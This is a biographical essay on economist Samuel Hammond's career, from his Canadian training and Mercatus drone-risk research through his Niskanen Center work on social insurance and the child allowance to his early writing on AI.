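# Samuel Hammond's career: from welfare economist at the Niskanen Center to AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation

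## Training in Canada and Virginia, and the first job in Washington (to 2016)

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian-born economist in Washington, D.C., who writes on artificial intelligence, technology and the welfare state. He is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that works on technology policy, and as of August 2026 he was also its director of artificial intelligence policy. He first became known at another think tank, the Niskanen Center, where he argued for child benefits.

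Think tanks research public policy and try to persuade lawmakers and officials to adopt their proposals. At Niskanen, Hammond worked on social insurance, meaning public programmes that protect people against losses such as unemployment, illness or childhood poverty. He now works on AI, including the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Both halves of his career concern state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. Talking to Sean Speer of The Hub, a Canadian outlet, Hammond contrasted a government that makes a fetish of procedure with one that pursues outcomes and has people competent enough to achieve them.

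### From Halifax to George Mason

The clearest record of Hammond's training is a short author note on the first page of Dourado and Hammond's *Do Consumer Drones Endanger the National Airspace?* (March 2016). He took a BA in economics with honours at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Nova Scotia. His first job after that was as a junior economist with the Canadian federal government, working on regional development. He went on to an MA in economics at Carleton University in Ottawa, then moved to Virginia for another MA at George Mason University.

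The government job was at the Atlantic Canada Opportunities Agency, a federal body that gives loans and grants to businesses and community projects in Canada's four Atlantic provinces, which have long been poorer than the country as a whole. Hammond told The Hub that he has always been interested in development policy, and he mentioned the agency as part of that interest. He compared the economy to a garden that a government cultivates, without planning every move as on a chessboard or leaving it entirely alone.

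In the Mercatus Center podcast *Sam Hammond on Welfare Reform and Social Insurance*, Hammond told the economist David Beckworth that the recession had drawn him into blogs on finance and macroeconomics, including those of Scott Sumner and Nick Rowe, who taught at Carleton. When choosing a graduate school, he paid little attention to rankings and picked Carleton for its bloggers. Rowe turned out to teach only undergraduates, but Hammond sat in on some of his lectures and admired how he used toy models and thought experiments to work through problems.

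The March 2016 note has no dates for the earlier steps, but Hammond told Beckworth that he had written a high-school book report on *Filthy Lucre*, which the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath published in 2009. The BA, the government job and the Carleton degree therefore all fit into the seven years or so before the note.

Biographies of Hammond differ on whether his government work was in "regional" or "rural" economic development. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* and the Federalist Society's *Sam Hammond*, a speaker page of the conservative lawyers' association, use "regional". The Niskanen Center's *Samuel Hammond* and the University of Michigan's *Sam Hammond & Taylor Jo Isenberg*, a page from an online course on basic income, use "rural". "Regional" has better support because the 2016 note, which is closest in time to the job, uses it, and because the agency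 serves a whole region, including cities.

Sources also disagree about how many master's degrees Hammond has. The Foundation for American Innovation credits him with "an MA" from George Mason and Carleton together, the Niskanen Center with two MAs, and the University of Michigan with only the one from Carleton. By March 2016 he had finished at Carleton and was studying at George Mason, so he certainly entered two programmes, and the Foundation's "an MA" is probably loose wording. An author note from October 2016 still lists only the Carleton degree. If that note was up to date, he finished at George Mason after he had started work in Washington.

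### What he took from Joseph Heath

Hammond told The Hub that he loved *The Rebel Sell* (2004), a left-wing critique of the counterculture by Heath and Andrew Potter. They argued that dropping out of society, or trying to "jam" its culture, did little to change policy, and that rebellion had itself become something to sell. Hammond's example was a coffee shop displaying Che Guevara's face. Early adopters buy what is edgy, then move on once others copy them and it loses its edge, so the rebel keeps the cycle of consumption going. Hammond called this a wake-up call to step outside such status games and look at society as a social scientist would.

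The larger lesson Hammond took from the book was that most social problems are collective action problems, in which each person acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose ten households share a stream, and each could spend $10 on a filter that gives all ten households, including the buyer, $2 worth of cleaner water each. A household that buys a filter alone pays $10 and gets back $2, so nobody buys. If all ten bought one, each would pay $10 and get back $20. The stream can stay dirty even if no household is greedy or deluded, so the remedy is a rule that binds all ten rather than a lecture on respect for nature.

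Hammond sees climate change as a "shallow" problem of incentives, with no deep ecological or cultural flaw behind it. He extended the diagnosis to crime, pandemic preparedness and race relations, where it is less obviously right. People can pollute without malice, but hostility between groups may be part of what has gone wrong between them, in which case changing incentives would address only some of the problem. A reviewer of Heath and Potter's *The Rebel Sell* had a related complaint in the Canadian Book Review Annual, finding them at times unfairly dismissive of the discontent behind the counterculture and too ready to judge a whole movement by its most suspect members. The reviewer thought the few concrete reforms they proposed were compelling, such as a change to the tax code to curb corporate advertising.

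The other formative book was Heath's earlier *The Efficient Society*, whose subtitle calls Canada "as close to utopia as it gets". Hammond went back to it after *Filthy Lucre*. Economists often use "efficiency" to mean a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, while most people hear it as a technical word for getting from A to B faster. The ten filters are a Pareto improvement because every household ends up $10 ahead. If a trade agreement raises one worker's income by $50 and cuts another's by $20, total income rises by $30, but the agreement is not a Pareto improvement because the second worker loses. If taxes and benefits then move $25 from the first worker to the second, the first is still $25 ahead and the second is $5 ahead, so the agreement and the transfer together are a Pareto improvement.

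According to Hammond, Heath argued that this test has a moral core. Its opposite is a change that hurts some people and helps no one, which Hammond called "gratuitous suffering". Heath held that Canadian policy relies on a norm of efficiency in this sense, while American policy relies on a norm of liberty. Hammond told Beckworth that many of Heath's examples came from the growth of Canada's social insurance, including its public health system.

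A strict Pareto test, which rejects any policy change that hurts somebody, would block nearly every reform. Economists often use a weaker test, which asks only whether the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. Hammond conceded to The Hub that nobody can meet the strict test literally, but he objects that the weaker one doesn't require the winners to actually compensate anyone. When the United States deregulated its airlines, fares fell, but small regional airports that had depended on cross-subsidies from busier routes closed, and some places became permanently worse off. He argued that a fuller commitment to efficiency should sometimes make a government slow down until it has institutions that share the gains. This is how he gets from free markets to social insurance, a combination he later called the free-market welfare state.

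He also specified that efficiency means gains for everyone who is party to the social contract, and said that nation-states define who that is in practice. A trade agreement that raises world income can therefore fail his test if it leaves part of one country's population behind.

Two other writers influenced Hammond less. He said that since his youth he had been a fan of Will Wilkinson, a libertarian writer who later became a colleague. He encountered Silicon Valley's thinking through Tyler Cowen, the George Mason economist who leads the Mercatus Center, and said the investor Peter Thiel had influenced him only indirectly, through Cowen. Cowen also coined "state-capacity libertarianism", the position that free markets need a strong and competent government. Hammond considers it compatible with his own view but distinct, because it mainly concerns how well the bureaucracy works.

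### Drones at the Mercatus Center

Mercatus, where Hammond held a graduate fellowship, is a research centre at George Mason that promotes market-oriented policy and trains graduate students. Hammond told The Hub that its programme did a great job of helping academic economists move into think tanks and, if they were citizens, federal agencies. He worked on technology policy at Mercatus.

The drone paper is a good example of that work. In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that owners of drones heavier than 250 grams would have to register them. Hammond and Eli Dourado, who directed the Mercatus technology policy programme, asked whether such drones endanger aircraft. No consumer drone had yet hit an aircraft in US airspace, so they studied bird strikes, for which the FAA had 25 years of reports.

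Dourado and Hammond estimated the chance of a collision from the 13,414 strikes by birds and flying mammals that pilots, airlines and airports reported in 2014, a population of about 10 billion birds, and a finding that the average bird spends half its time in the air. The result was about 0.00003 collisions per 100,000 hours of bird flight. They estimated the harm from a collision with a regression on strikes by single animals since 2009. An animal of about 2 kg damages the aircraft roughly 20 per cent of the time, and injures or kills someone on board about 0.2 per cent of the time. Multiplied together, these figures give one damaging collision for every 1.87 million years that a 2 kg drone spends in the air, and one injury or death for every 187 million years. They called the risk minimal.

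The result depends on how closely a drone resembles a bird. Dourado and Hammond admitted that drones contain harder materials and that nobody had tested jet engines against them. They expected the true collision rate to be far lower than the birds' rate, because operators can steer clear of aircraft and batteries soon run out. The point about steering is fair, but short battery life reduces the number of collisions per drone each year, not the rate per hour of flight, which their main figures measure. Their rate is also an average over 10 billion birds, most of them far from any runway, so a hobbyist flying beside an airport may run a much higher risk.

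The paper drew wide notice for a student's work. Fortune covered it in *FAA overstating risk drones pose to airliners* (2016), and the BBC in *Small drone risks to aircraft 'minimal'*. The BBC report overstated the case by saying that 3 per cent of strikes cause damage when the bird weighs about as much as a domestic drone. In the paper, that figure is for small birds, and the estimate for a 2 kg animal is the 20 per cent given above.

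### The move to Niskanen

Hammond left for the Niskanen Center within months, starting around 1 June 2016, according to C-SPAN's *Samuel Hammond* page. The center announced him as head of a new poverty and welfare policy department, though his author notes from that year give his title as poverty and welfare policy analyst. Hammond told Beckworth that Jerry Taylor had founded Niskanen as a refuge for libertarians who wanted to branch out from orthodoxy. Taylor departed from that orthodoxy by taking climate change seriously, and Hammond by thinking that a welfare state can be efficient and can complement markets.

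Hammond told The Hub some years later that Niskanen hired him while he was still in the George Mason programme. He thought he was hired so quickly only because he already had a "rich portfolio" of writing on how libertarian and classical liberal philosophy relates to politics. He also said he was in the right place at the right time. Niskanen was young and heterodox, and its vice president for policy was then Wilkinson, the writer he had long admired.

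Documents from 2016 support the timing. He was a George Mason student in March, and in October he was working at Niskanen while still a Mercatus fellow. He is the only source for why he was hired, and he named none of the pieces in the portfolio. The drone paper, which uses regressions and strike data, differs from the kind of writing he credits for the job.

On 23 August 2016 Hammond published an early article on his new subject, *The Libertarian Case Against the 1996 Welfare Law*. Addressing his fellow libertarians, he complained that for two decades "we toed the conservative line" on programme cuts (Hammond, 2016). Two pages from his years as a Niskanen analyst, Talk Poverty's *Samuel Hammond* (the author page for that article) and Brink News' *Samuel Hammond*, give his Twitter handle as @hamandcheese. He kept the handle after he turned to AI, and the podcast notes for From the New World's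 *Samuel Hammond* link to it.

Hammond kept working on technology after he took up poverty. *Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond 2016), published in October, called on the FAA to replace its 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States with a noise limit. The ban existed because of the sonic boom, the shock wave that an aircraft trails when it flies faster than sound. Concorde's boom typically measured 105 to 110 decibels. By 2012, NASA-funded researchers had used a wind tunnel to test scale models of aircraft whose booms would sound like 79 decibels, about as loud as a car passing ten feet away.

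The economic argument relied on learning curves, the tendency of an industry to make something better and more cheaply as it makes more of it. Dourado and Hammond argued that supersonic flight should have begun with small business jets for rich customers and then moved on to airliners. The ban removed that first step, because only a quarter of small civil aircraft operations are over water. Concorde instead began as an airliner with up to 125 seats, was built with government money, and flew for 27 years without a redesign. The evidence of demand is the weakest part of the case. The market studies in the paper forecast sales of 180 to 600 jets over ten or twenty years, but most of the studies came from companies that hoped to build such jets.

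Hammond expected readers to wonder why a poverty analyst was writing about supersonic planes. In *Make America Boom Again*, a Niskanen post with the same title as the paper, Hammond (2016) replied that anyone who cares about the poor should worry about technological stagnation before anything else. New products start as luxuries and spread, he wrote, as mobile phones did from Wall Street to poor farmers in Africa. Phones are a favourable example because their price collapsed, and the price of a supersonic ticket might not. Similarly, he told Beckworth that switching from technology to welfare felt like the same work, because whenever he argued for a welfare reform he imagined an opponent who cared only about economic growth, and he did not want to propose anything that would slow growth.

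## Poverty and welfare policy at the Niskanen Center, 2016 to 2022

The Niskanen Center opened in January 2015 as a nonpartisan think tank. According to its *Conspectus* (2019), the center works for an "open society" that is open to trade, free inquiry, the poor, and people who want to enter or leave.

Hammond said in Spotlight on Poverty's *Niskanen Center's Sam Hammond on Mitt Romney's plan* (2021) that he had been director of the poverty and welfare programme since 2016, which is consistent with the center's announcement of him as the programme's head. But he signed an op-ed in May 2017 as an analyst (Hammond, 2017) and used the same title on a paper a year later. He was director of poverty and welfare policy by the time of Macro Musings' *Sam Hammond and Brink Lindsey on Faster Growth, Fairer Growth*, a podcast about a report from autumn 2020. A later page on the Niskanen Center website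 lists him as a resident senior fellow.

### The free-market welfare state

*The Free-Market Welfare State* (2018) sets out the position behind most of Hammond's work at Niskanen. He later told The Hub that he wrote the paper to explain why someone with his libertarian background supports a large social insurance system.

The argument starts from creative destruction, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new industries rise as old ones fail. Schumpeter expected the people it hurt to turn against capitalism and stifle it. Hammond saw something similar in the "China shock", the surge of imports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The imports lowered prices for millions of Americans and destroyed nearly two million jobs. In the regions that competed most with Chinese goods, disability insurance responded more than twice as strongly to the shock as unemployment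 insurance and federal aid for trade-displaced workers combined. Hammond cited research linking the shock to political polarisation and the presidential campaigns of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump.

Hammond argued that the size of a government's budget is a poor measure of freedom, rejecting the usual libertarian objection that a bigger welfare state means less freedom. Like the economist Friedrich Hayek, he thinks of freedom as the ability to plan one's own life without domination by others. Rent control and occupational licensing forbid particular choices and bargains, while a universal benefit paid for by general taxation leaves people to make their own. He called the two approaches the "interventionist state" and the "social insurance state", with Venezuela and Sweden as his examples.

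He then tried to show the difference with data. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, scores countries on twelve measures of economic freedom, three of which penalise large governments. Hammond dropped those three and plotted a combined score from the other nine against the income that each country's social programmes guarantee. Among developed countries, those with freer markets tended to have more generous income support. The United States was the clearest exception, with fairly free markets and a patchy safety net.

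The chart counters the claim that social insurance and free markets cannot coexist. It is much weaker evidence that social insurance makes markets freer, because countries with competent, trusted governments may be better at both. Hammond traced Denmark's system to a century-old compromise between labour and capital, which another country cannot simply legislate. Dropping the size of government from the score also removes taxation, which is much of what libertarians object to.

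Denmark was also his main example of how insurance helps a market work. The country has few statutory labour laws, so employers can lay off workers fairly easily, but those workers get generous benefits and help with finding another job. About one in five Danes changes jobs every year. Hammond contrasted them with American workers who stay in a job to keep their health insurance. It isn't clear from the Danish figure how much of the movement is due to the insurance, since light regulation also makes it easier to dismiss people. He had better evidence from the economist Gareth Olds, who studied an expansion of food stamps, the American benefit for buying groceries. Olds found that newly eligible households were 20 per cent more likely to start a business, whether or not they claimed the benefit, as one would expect if they valued it as protection against failure.

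The last step in Hammond's argument is a political version of the idea of efficiency he had taken from Joseph Heath. People who lose from open markets will demand protection, he argued, and without social insurance they will turn to tariffs, bailouts and licensing rules. In 2012 falling demand forced Vestas, a Danish wind turbine maker, to lay off about a sixth of its workers, and the Danish government refused its request for a bailout. Hammond thought refusing was easier in a country where pensions do not depend on the employer. General Motors, by contrast, had $100 billion in unfunded pension obligations when it was failing in 2008, and the US government was under immense pressure to rescue it.

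He wanted benefits to be universal where possible, portable between jobs, and paid in cash. He argued that narrow programmes attract lobbies, as when dairy companies fought to keep fruit and vegetables out of a nutrition programme for mothers and infants. He also wanted to link working-age benefits to past employment, a principle that later complicated his defence of unconditional payments to parents. The paper mentions artificial intelligence once, as one of the "far bigger technological disruptions" that made reform urgent.

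### Adding growth and state capacity

*Faster Growth, Fairer Growth* (Lindsey and Hammond, 2020) turned the idea into a broad reform programme. Brink Lindsey was a vice president at Niskanen and had previously been one at the libertarian Cato Institute. The 2018 paper was mostly about how to protect people from economic change. The new report also covered why the American economy was changing so slowly and why its government was so bad at carrying out its plans.

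*A New Policy Synthesis*, by Lindsey and Hammond, opens with the slowdown in economic growth. Output per person grew by about 2 per cent a year over the twentieth century, but only a little over 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2018. They blamed part of this on forces no government controls, such as the end of the rapid rise in schooling. They blamed the rest on regulatory capture, in which insiders bend rules to their own benefit, and pointed to finance, housing and health care. Local zoning rules, for instance, keep housing scarce in the most productive cities, so workers who would earn more there cannot afford to move.

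Lindsey and Hammond used the pandemic to make their case for state capacity. They thought the worst failures were in jobs that only government could do, though the Food and Drug Administration's slowness to approve new tests also fit the libertarian complaint about heavy-handed government. They argued that more spending was not enough, citing California as a rich, high-spending state with unaffordable housing and rolling blackouts. They wanted simpler government, with clear rules instead of case-by-case balancing and direct payments instead of tax breaks.

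They noted that most of their proposals would improve both growth and equality, and took this as evidence that their underlying vision was sound. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen the proposals themselves. Some reforms force a choice between growth and equality, as Hammond acknowledged when he discussed airline deregulation with The Hub.

### Paying parents

Hammond worked on a child allowance longer than on any other part of this programme. His department's first publication, in 2016, was *Toward a Universal Child Benefit*, and he drew the political lesson from Canada. In a debate published as American Compass' *Family Feud Child Allowance Edition* (2021), he described how a populist revolt had split the Canadian right. Stephen Harper, the first politician Hammond voted for, reunited it partly through an economic programme that included a universal child allowance in 2006. According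 to Hammond's 2018 paper, the allowance replaced several smaller programmes and headed off demand for nationalised daycare. Because it was cash, it suited both stay-at-home and working parents.

Hammond and Robert Orr, his Niskanen colleague, made the fullest American version of the argument in *The Conservative Case for a Child Allowance* (2021). The United States had the highest child poverty rate in the developed world after taxes and benefits, and spent only 0.1 per cent of its national income on cash benefits for families. Matching the average for rich countries would cost about $200 billion more a year. Hammond and Orr added that Americans were having fewer children than they wanted, and that an allowance would let Congress abolish programmes that penalise marriage. Ball's profile of Niskanen for TIME, *The most interesting think tank in American politics* (2023), described the pamphlet's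 cover, a large pink fetus in front of a globe. Hammond told her that no liberal child-welfare group would have produced it.

One of his more speculative arguments, made in the American Compass debate, was that if federal regulators value a human life at $10 million, creating a new life should also count as about $10 million of value. As he acknowledged, regulators derive such figures from existing people. They use the figures to decide how much to spend on reducing risks to those people. His argument also requires the moral claim that bringing someone into existence is as valuable as saving someone who already exists.

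His more practical complaint was about the child tax credit, the main federal benefit for families. Before 2021 it was worth up to $2,000 per child, but a family that owed no income tax could receive only 15 per cent of its earnings above $2,500, up to $1,400 per child, so a parent with no earnings got nothing. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, calculated that a family with two school-age children and $6,000 in earnings got $525. A single parent of two had to earn at least $29,400 to receive the full $4,000.

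### The Romney plan

In February 2021 Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, proposed the *Family Security Act* (2021), which would have replaced the child tax credit with a monthly allowance. It would have paid $350 a month for each child under six and $250 for each child from six to seventeen, with no minimum earnings requirement. The allowance would have shrunk only at incomes above $200,000 for a single parent and $400,000 for a couple.

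To pay for this, Romney would have cut other benefits. The largest cut was to the earned income tax credit (EITC), a wage subsidy for low-paid workers that rises with the number of children. He would also have ended Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main cash welfare programme, along with a tax credit for childcare, the "head of household" tax status that favours single parents, and the deduction for state and local taxes.

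Under the old child tax credit, a single mother with children aged four and seven who earned $15,000 a year received $1,875, or 15 per cent of her earnings above $2,500. Romney's allowance would have paid her $4,200 for the younger child and $3,000 for the older. The table also includes the EITC and the tax she would owe without head of household status, using the 2022 figures in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Romney Child Tax Credit Proposal Is Step Forward But Falls Short*.

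| | Old law | Romney's 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Child benefit | $1,875 | $7,200 |
| EITC | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Income tax | $0 | −$205 |
| Total | $7,875 | $8,995 |

She gains $1,120, much less than the $5,325 rise in her child benefit. If both children were in school, the allowance would be $1,200 smaller and she would lose $80. A mother with no earnings would gain $7,200, minus any TANF she had been receiving. In *Should Congress Trade Temporary Assistance for Needy Families For A Child Allowance?*, Maag and Hahn noted that only about 3 per cent of parents receive TANF in a typical month, but warned that ending it would severely hurt some very poor families.

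The $2,000 in the table is the maximum EITC for a single parent given in *Incentive Effects of the Romney and Biden/Neal Child Tax Credit Proposals* (Osorio and Ricco 2021), which puts the maximum for couples with children at $3,000. *Factsheet* (Hammond and Orr 2021) gives only $1,000 for single parents and $2,000 for couples. Romney's own summary supports the higher figures. In its example, benefits for a couple with children aged four and nine rise from $7,041 to $9,359. The allowance accounts for $7,200 of the new total, which leaves an EITC of $2,159, more than the *Factsheet* maximum for a couple.

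Hammond also misdescribed how Romney would pay for the plan. He told Spotlight on Poverty that ending the state and local tax deduction, a tax rise on the wealthy, was the largest source of money "by far". *Sen. Romney's Child Tax Reform Proposal*, by York and Watson, reports Romney's own estimates that this would save $25.2 billion a year, compared with $46.5 billion from the EITC. Low-paid workers would therefore have given up more than Hammond's description suggested, although many would have got the money back through the allowance.

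Accounts differ on how much of the plan was Hammond's. His link to Romney goes back at least to December 2019, when Romney and the Democratic senator Michael Bennet proposed a compromise that made the child tax credit fully refundable, meaning that even parents who owed no tax could receive all of it. National Review (2019) reported that Hammond and Josh McCabe, an academic at Endicott College, had already analysed that proposal and favoured it. Hammond and Orr published poverty estimates by race and by state for Romney's larger plan on the day it appeared in February 2021, so they had almost certainly seen it in advance. Spotlight on Poverty wrote in its interview that Hammond had "helped author" the plan, and called him "a chief adviser" in *Romney Previews Spirited Senate Child Allowance Debate*. At the event covered in that second article, Romney credited his own staff as the driving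 force.

These documents support calling Hammond an important outside adviser, but they don't show that he wrote the plan. Ball went further and wrote that Congress had put versions of Hammond's child allowance into Trump's 2017 tax law and Joe Biden's 2021 relief law. That exaggerates how closely the 2017 law resembled Hammond's proposal, since it still paid the poorest families little or nothing. Hammond said that Niskanen had worked with Senator Marco Rubio on the 2017 law, and with Bennet and Senator Sherrod Brown on the bill that became the basis for Biden's credit.

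### The dispute over work and marriage

The plan divided conservatives, and Hammond's main opponent was Scott Winship, who directed poverty studies at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In the American Compass debate on 10 February 2021, Winship said that subsidising parenthood also meant subsidising single parents, including those who did not work, and that some people who would otherwise have married might choose to raise children alone. He feared that the payments would entrench poverty in the long run, even if they reduced it at first.

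Winship relied on three bodies of evidence. A study of the 1990s welfare reforms attributed 3 points of an 11-point rise in single mothers' employment to work requirements and time limits. In 1970s experiments that guaranteed families an income, single mothers cut their hours by about 15 per cent. When food stamps spread across the country in the 1960s and early 1970s, single mothers' employment fell by 25 percentage points, according to a 2012 study. Winship acknowledged that there were good studies on both sides.

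Hammond answered that the 1970s experiments had offered far more money, enough to lift a family to the poverty line, and had withdrawn 50 to 80 cents for each dollar earned. Romney's allowance was much smaller and would not shrink as a poor parent earned more. Standard estimates implied that it would reduce work by about one hour a week. He put more weight on a study of Canada's 2006 allowance, which found that never-married mothers worked more after the payments began. The main group that worked less was married women without a degree who had a young child at home. Winship pointed out that the Canadian payment was only $100 a month, that the study covered less than three years, and that Canada had other benefits, such as generous paid leave, that the United States lacked.

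Neither man had evidence about a payment the size Romney proposed. Winship's harder question was about the EITC, which rewards work directly. In the example above, a mother who moves from no job to one paying $15,000 gains $22,875 under the old law, counting her wages and both credits. Under Romney's plan she gains $16,795, because she would have received the allowance anyway. Her reward for working falls by about a quarter. Ending TANF would offset some of this drop for the few mothers who receive it, since they lose that benefit as they earn. Winship raised the EITC twice, but Hammond mostly discussed how parents respond to extra income and said little about the smaller reward for work.

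Osorio and Ricco found a similar effect among couples. For married parents with incomes under $45,000, the plan would have raised the effective tax rate on an extra dollar of earnings by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

Hammond's side had a stronger case on marriage. The population researcher Lyman Stone calculated in the Institute for Family Studies' *Romney's 'Family Security Act' Is Pro-Marriage* that the old rules could cost some two-earner couples nearly a tenth of their income if they married. Romney's plan would have shrunk that penalty and given couples with incomes under $40,000 a small bonus for marrying. But Stone's figures cover the financial incentive to marry, and Winship also worried that cash would make single parenthood easier to afford. Stone conceded that mothers' workforce participation had fallen after Poland introduced a child allowance in 2016.

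Hammond did not think a flat allowance needed a work requirement, but as a compromise he proposed that parents qualify if they had worked a minimum number of hours over the previous two years. That would have brought the allowance closer to the contributory principle in his 2018 paper. Romney also said he was open to such a condition.

### What became of the two plans

Congress passed Biden's version in March 2021. For one year, it raised the child tax credit to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child, and paid the full amount to parents with no earnings. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimated that child poverty, measured by monthly income, was nearly 30 per cent lower in December 2021 than it would have been without the expansion.

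Hammond had expected the payments to be hard to take away, telling Spotlight on Poverty that Republicans would find it awkward to oppose monthly cheques just before an election. But the expansion lapsed at the end of 2021. The Tax Policy Center's *Comparing Plans to Reduce Child Poverty* records that the House passed an extension but the Senate never took it up. In January 2022 Hammond published an article called *Meeting Manchin in the Middle*, a reference to Joe Manchin, the Democratic senator whose opposition had blocked the bill.

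In June 2022 Romney released a revised plan with two Republican co-sponsors. It kept the same annual amounts, but parents would have to earn $10,000 a year to receive them in full, and those with no earnings would get nothing. The plan closest to Hammond's own work now included a work requirement, which he had argued against the previous October in *Five Reasons the Child Tax Credit Shouldn't Have a Work Requirement*. In 2021 Hammond and Orr had estimated that the original plan would cut child poverty by about a third. The Niskanen Center's *Analysis of the Family Security Act 2.0* put the reduction under the new version at 12.6 per cent. Congress enacted neither version.

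### Technology and industry

Hammond also worked on subjects other than welfare at Niskanen. He worked on supersonic flight in 2016, and in 2019 he wrote an essay for *National Affairs* about the China shock's effect on American industry. Sean Speer, who interviewed him for The Hub, summarised the essay as arguing that factory closures had destroyed "process knowledge", the practical know-how of making things, and that some of it was lost permanently. Hammond told Speer that bringing back the lost jobs was the wrong goal. He preferred something like Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which help small and medium-sized manufacturers improve their methods, and said that similar American programmes were a fraction of the size. In September 2021 he and Daniel Takash published *Cost Disease Socialism*, on how governments damage their budgets when they subsidise a good while restricting its supply.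 A year later, in an op-ed with Gabriela Rodriguez, he called the main federal programme for innovative small businesses "broken".

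## Second Best and the turn to AI, 2022 to early 2023

While still at Niskanen, Hammond began writing *Second Best*, a Substack newsletter. In November 2026 the newsletter index Reletter gave its age as four years, which puts its founding in about 2022. It was running by 20 November 2022, when Hammond publicised one of its essays on Twitter. It published 58 issues in four years, little more than one a month, although Reletter lists it as weekly.

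Hammond's early posts on Second Best covered a wide range of subjects and included a five-part series on what others could learn from the institutional success of the Mormon church. In a conversation of more than three hours on the podcast From the New World, he also discussed care work, critical theory and Georgism, the doctrine that governments should tax the value of land. Some of his later writing on AI and government, including *AI and Leviathan* (2023), first appeared on Second Best.

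Hammond's motto on Reletter is "The world is second best, at best." "Second best" is a technical term in economics. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for perfect efficiency, meeting all the others may leave it worse off. Suppose a factory spends $6 on each unit it makes and does $4 of damage through untaxed pollution. Three customers would pay $14, $9 and $7. A monopolist earns most by charging $14 and selling one unit, which leaves society $4 ahead after the pollution. Competition would push the price down to $6, so all three customers would buy. They would get goods worth $30 to them, but production and pollution would also cost $30, so society would gain nothing. Breaking up the monopoly would remove one flaw but eliminate the $4 gain, because the pollution would still be untaxed.

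The motto fits this theory. Hammond's view of airline deregulation has a similar logic, since he thought opening a market could do harm when nothing compensated the losers. But the motto also fits the everyday sense of "second best" as settling for less than the ideal, as does the newsletter's tagline, "Imperfect takes with uncertain payoff".

### An essay on effective altruism

That November he publicised the essay *Why I'm not (exactly) an Effective Altruist* (2022). Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, was in the news because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had filed for bankruptcy nine days earlier. FTX's founder was one of the movement's main donors.

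Hammond argued that effective altruists have the relation between moral theory and moral life backwards. He thought that people get their norms from shared social practices, and that a theory such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce, only puts some of those norms into words. In his view, anyone who treats the theory as the source of morality lets one commitment override the rest. He wrote that he would not steal his colleagues' lunches to feed the homeless, even if that raised total welfare. But he accepted broadly utilitarian reasoning for judging the economy as a whole, and said that effective altruists' thinking on cash transfers had directly influenced his work on child allowances.

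He was harder on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a main priority today. He pictured longtermists peering through a telescope into the far future "while our institutions crumble in the present". He also drew conclusions from the idea that many of its supporters would dislike. Tyler Cowen, the George Mason economist, had argued for giving the welfare of future and living people equal weight, which makes economic growth enormously important. After a century, an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is more than two and a half times as rich as one that started level with it and grew by 1 per cent. On this reasoning, a government should choose growth over equality whenever the two conflict, and should limit spending on the elderly. Hammond's example was South Korea, where pensions are meagre.

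Hammond wrote that his own contribution was to reject the supposed trade-off. He argued that strong social insurance enables and accelerates sustainable growth because it compensates the people who lose from creative destruction. South Korea is a difficult case for this argument, since it became rich quickly without much social insurance. He could answer that such growth eventually provokes a backlash, but he offered no evidence of one in the thread.

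Hammond did not mention AI in the thread either, although the danger of advanced AI was already one of effective altruism's main concerns. Sixteen days later he published an essay on the future of AI.

### Kurzweil and the mind as a computer

In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond said he first became interested in AI as a young kid, through philosophy of mind, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. He recalled debating whether the mind is a computer and deciding early on that, by some description, it is.

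He had given a more specific account in 2023, in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast that The Cognitive Revolution republished as *AGI and Institutional Disruption*. He said he had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) as a kid. In it, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by about 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that people could not tell it from a human in conversation. In his December 2022 essay, Hammond had instead named Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as the book that made a significant impact on him as a kid, though he may well have read both.

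These accounts are all recollections, and the one from 2022 deserves the most weight because Hammond wrote it before he had a job in technology policy to explain. His earlier publications show a long-standing interest in technology but little in AI. His 2016 technology papers are about drones and supersonic aircraft, and his 2018 paper on the free-market welfare state mentions AI once.

### "Before the flood"

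Hammond published *Before the flood*, subtitled "Ruminations on the future of AI", on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He opened by defending Kurzweil against critics who point to his bold predictions, which often missed. In a passage reprinted by From the New World, Hammond wrote that Kurzweil had used a crude method, extending exponential trends far beyond the data, and had "still got an awful lot right".

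He explained his faith in this method more fully in the 2023 interview. Kurzweil's main trend was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Hammond thought such trends let a forecaster set bounds on what will be possible without knowing which invention will come next. He also argued that when oil becomes expensive, companies look for new ways to extract it, so an economist could have predicted new supplies without having heard of fracking. The gold rush in AI, he said on The Cognitive Revolution, would likewise lead somebody to find the right combination of designs within ten years.

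Kurzweil's record is a weaker test of the method than Hammond suggested. Kurzweil had predicted that people would be wearing augmented-reality glasses by 2019, and Hammond gave him partial credit because Google Glass came out in 2013. But it is easier to predict that a company will sell a device than that people will wear it. People also tend to remember the forecasters whose trends continued. The comparison with oil is also incomplete, because heavy spending can only find a design if one exists. In AI, though, the trend has so far matched Hammond's expectations.

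Hammond treated ChatGPT as an early sign of something much larger. In a sequel, *How to profit off AI*, he conceded that the first essay might have been "a bit of a downer" and said he had not meant it to be. He expected AI to disrupt many industries and organisations in the near term while bringing enormous social benefits. He wrote that the disruption of institutions might even be one of AI's greatest blessings if it was managed well, and compared it to earlier cases of creative destruction.

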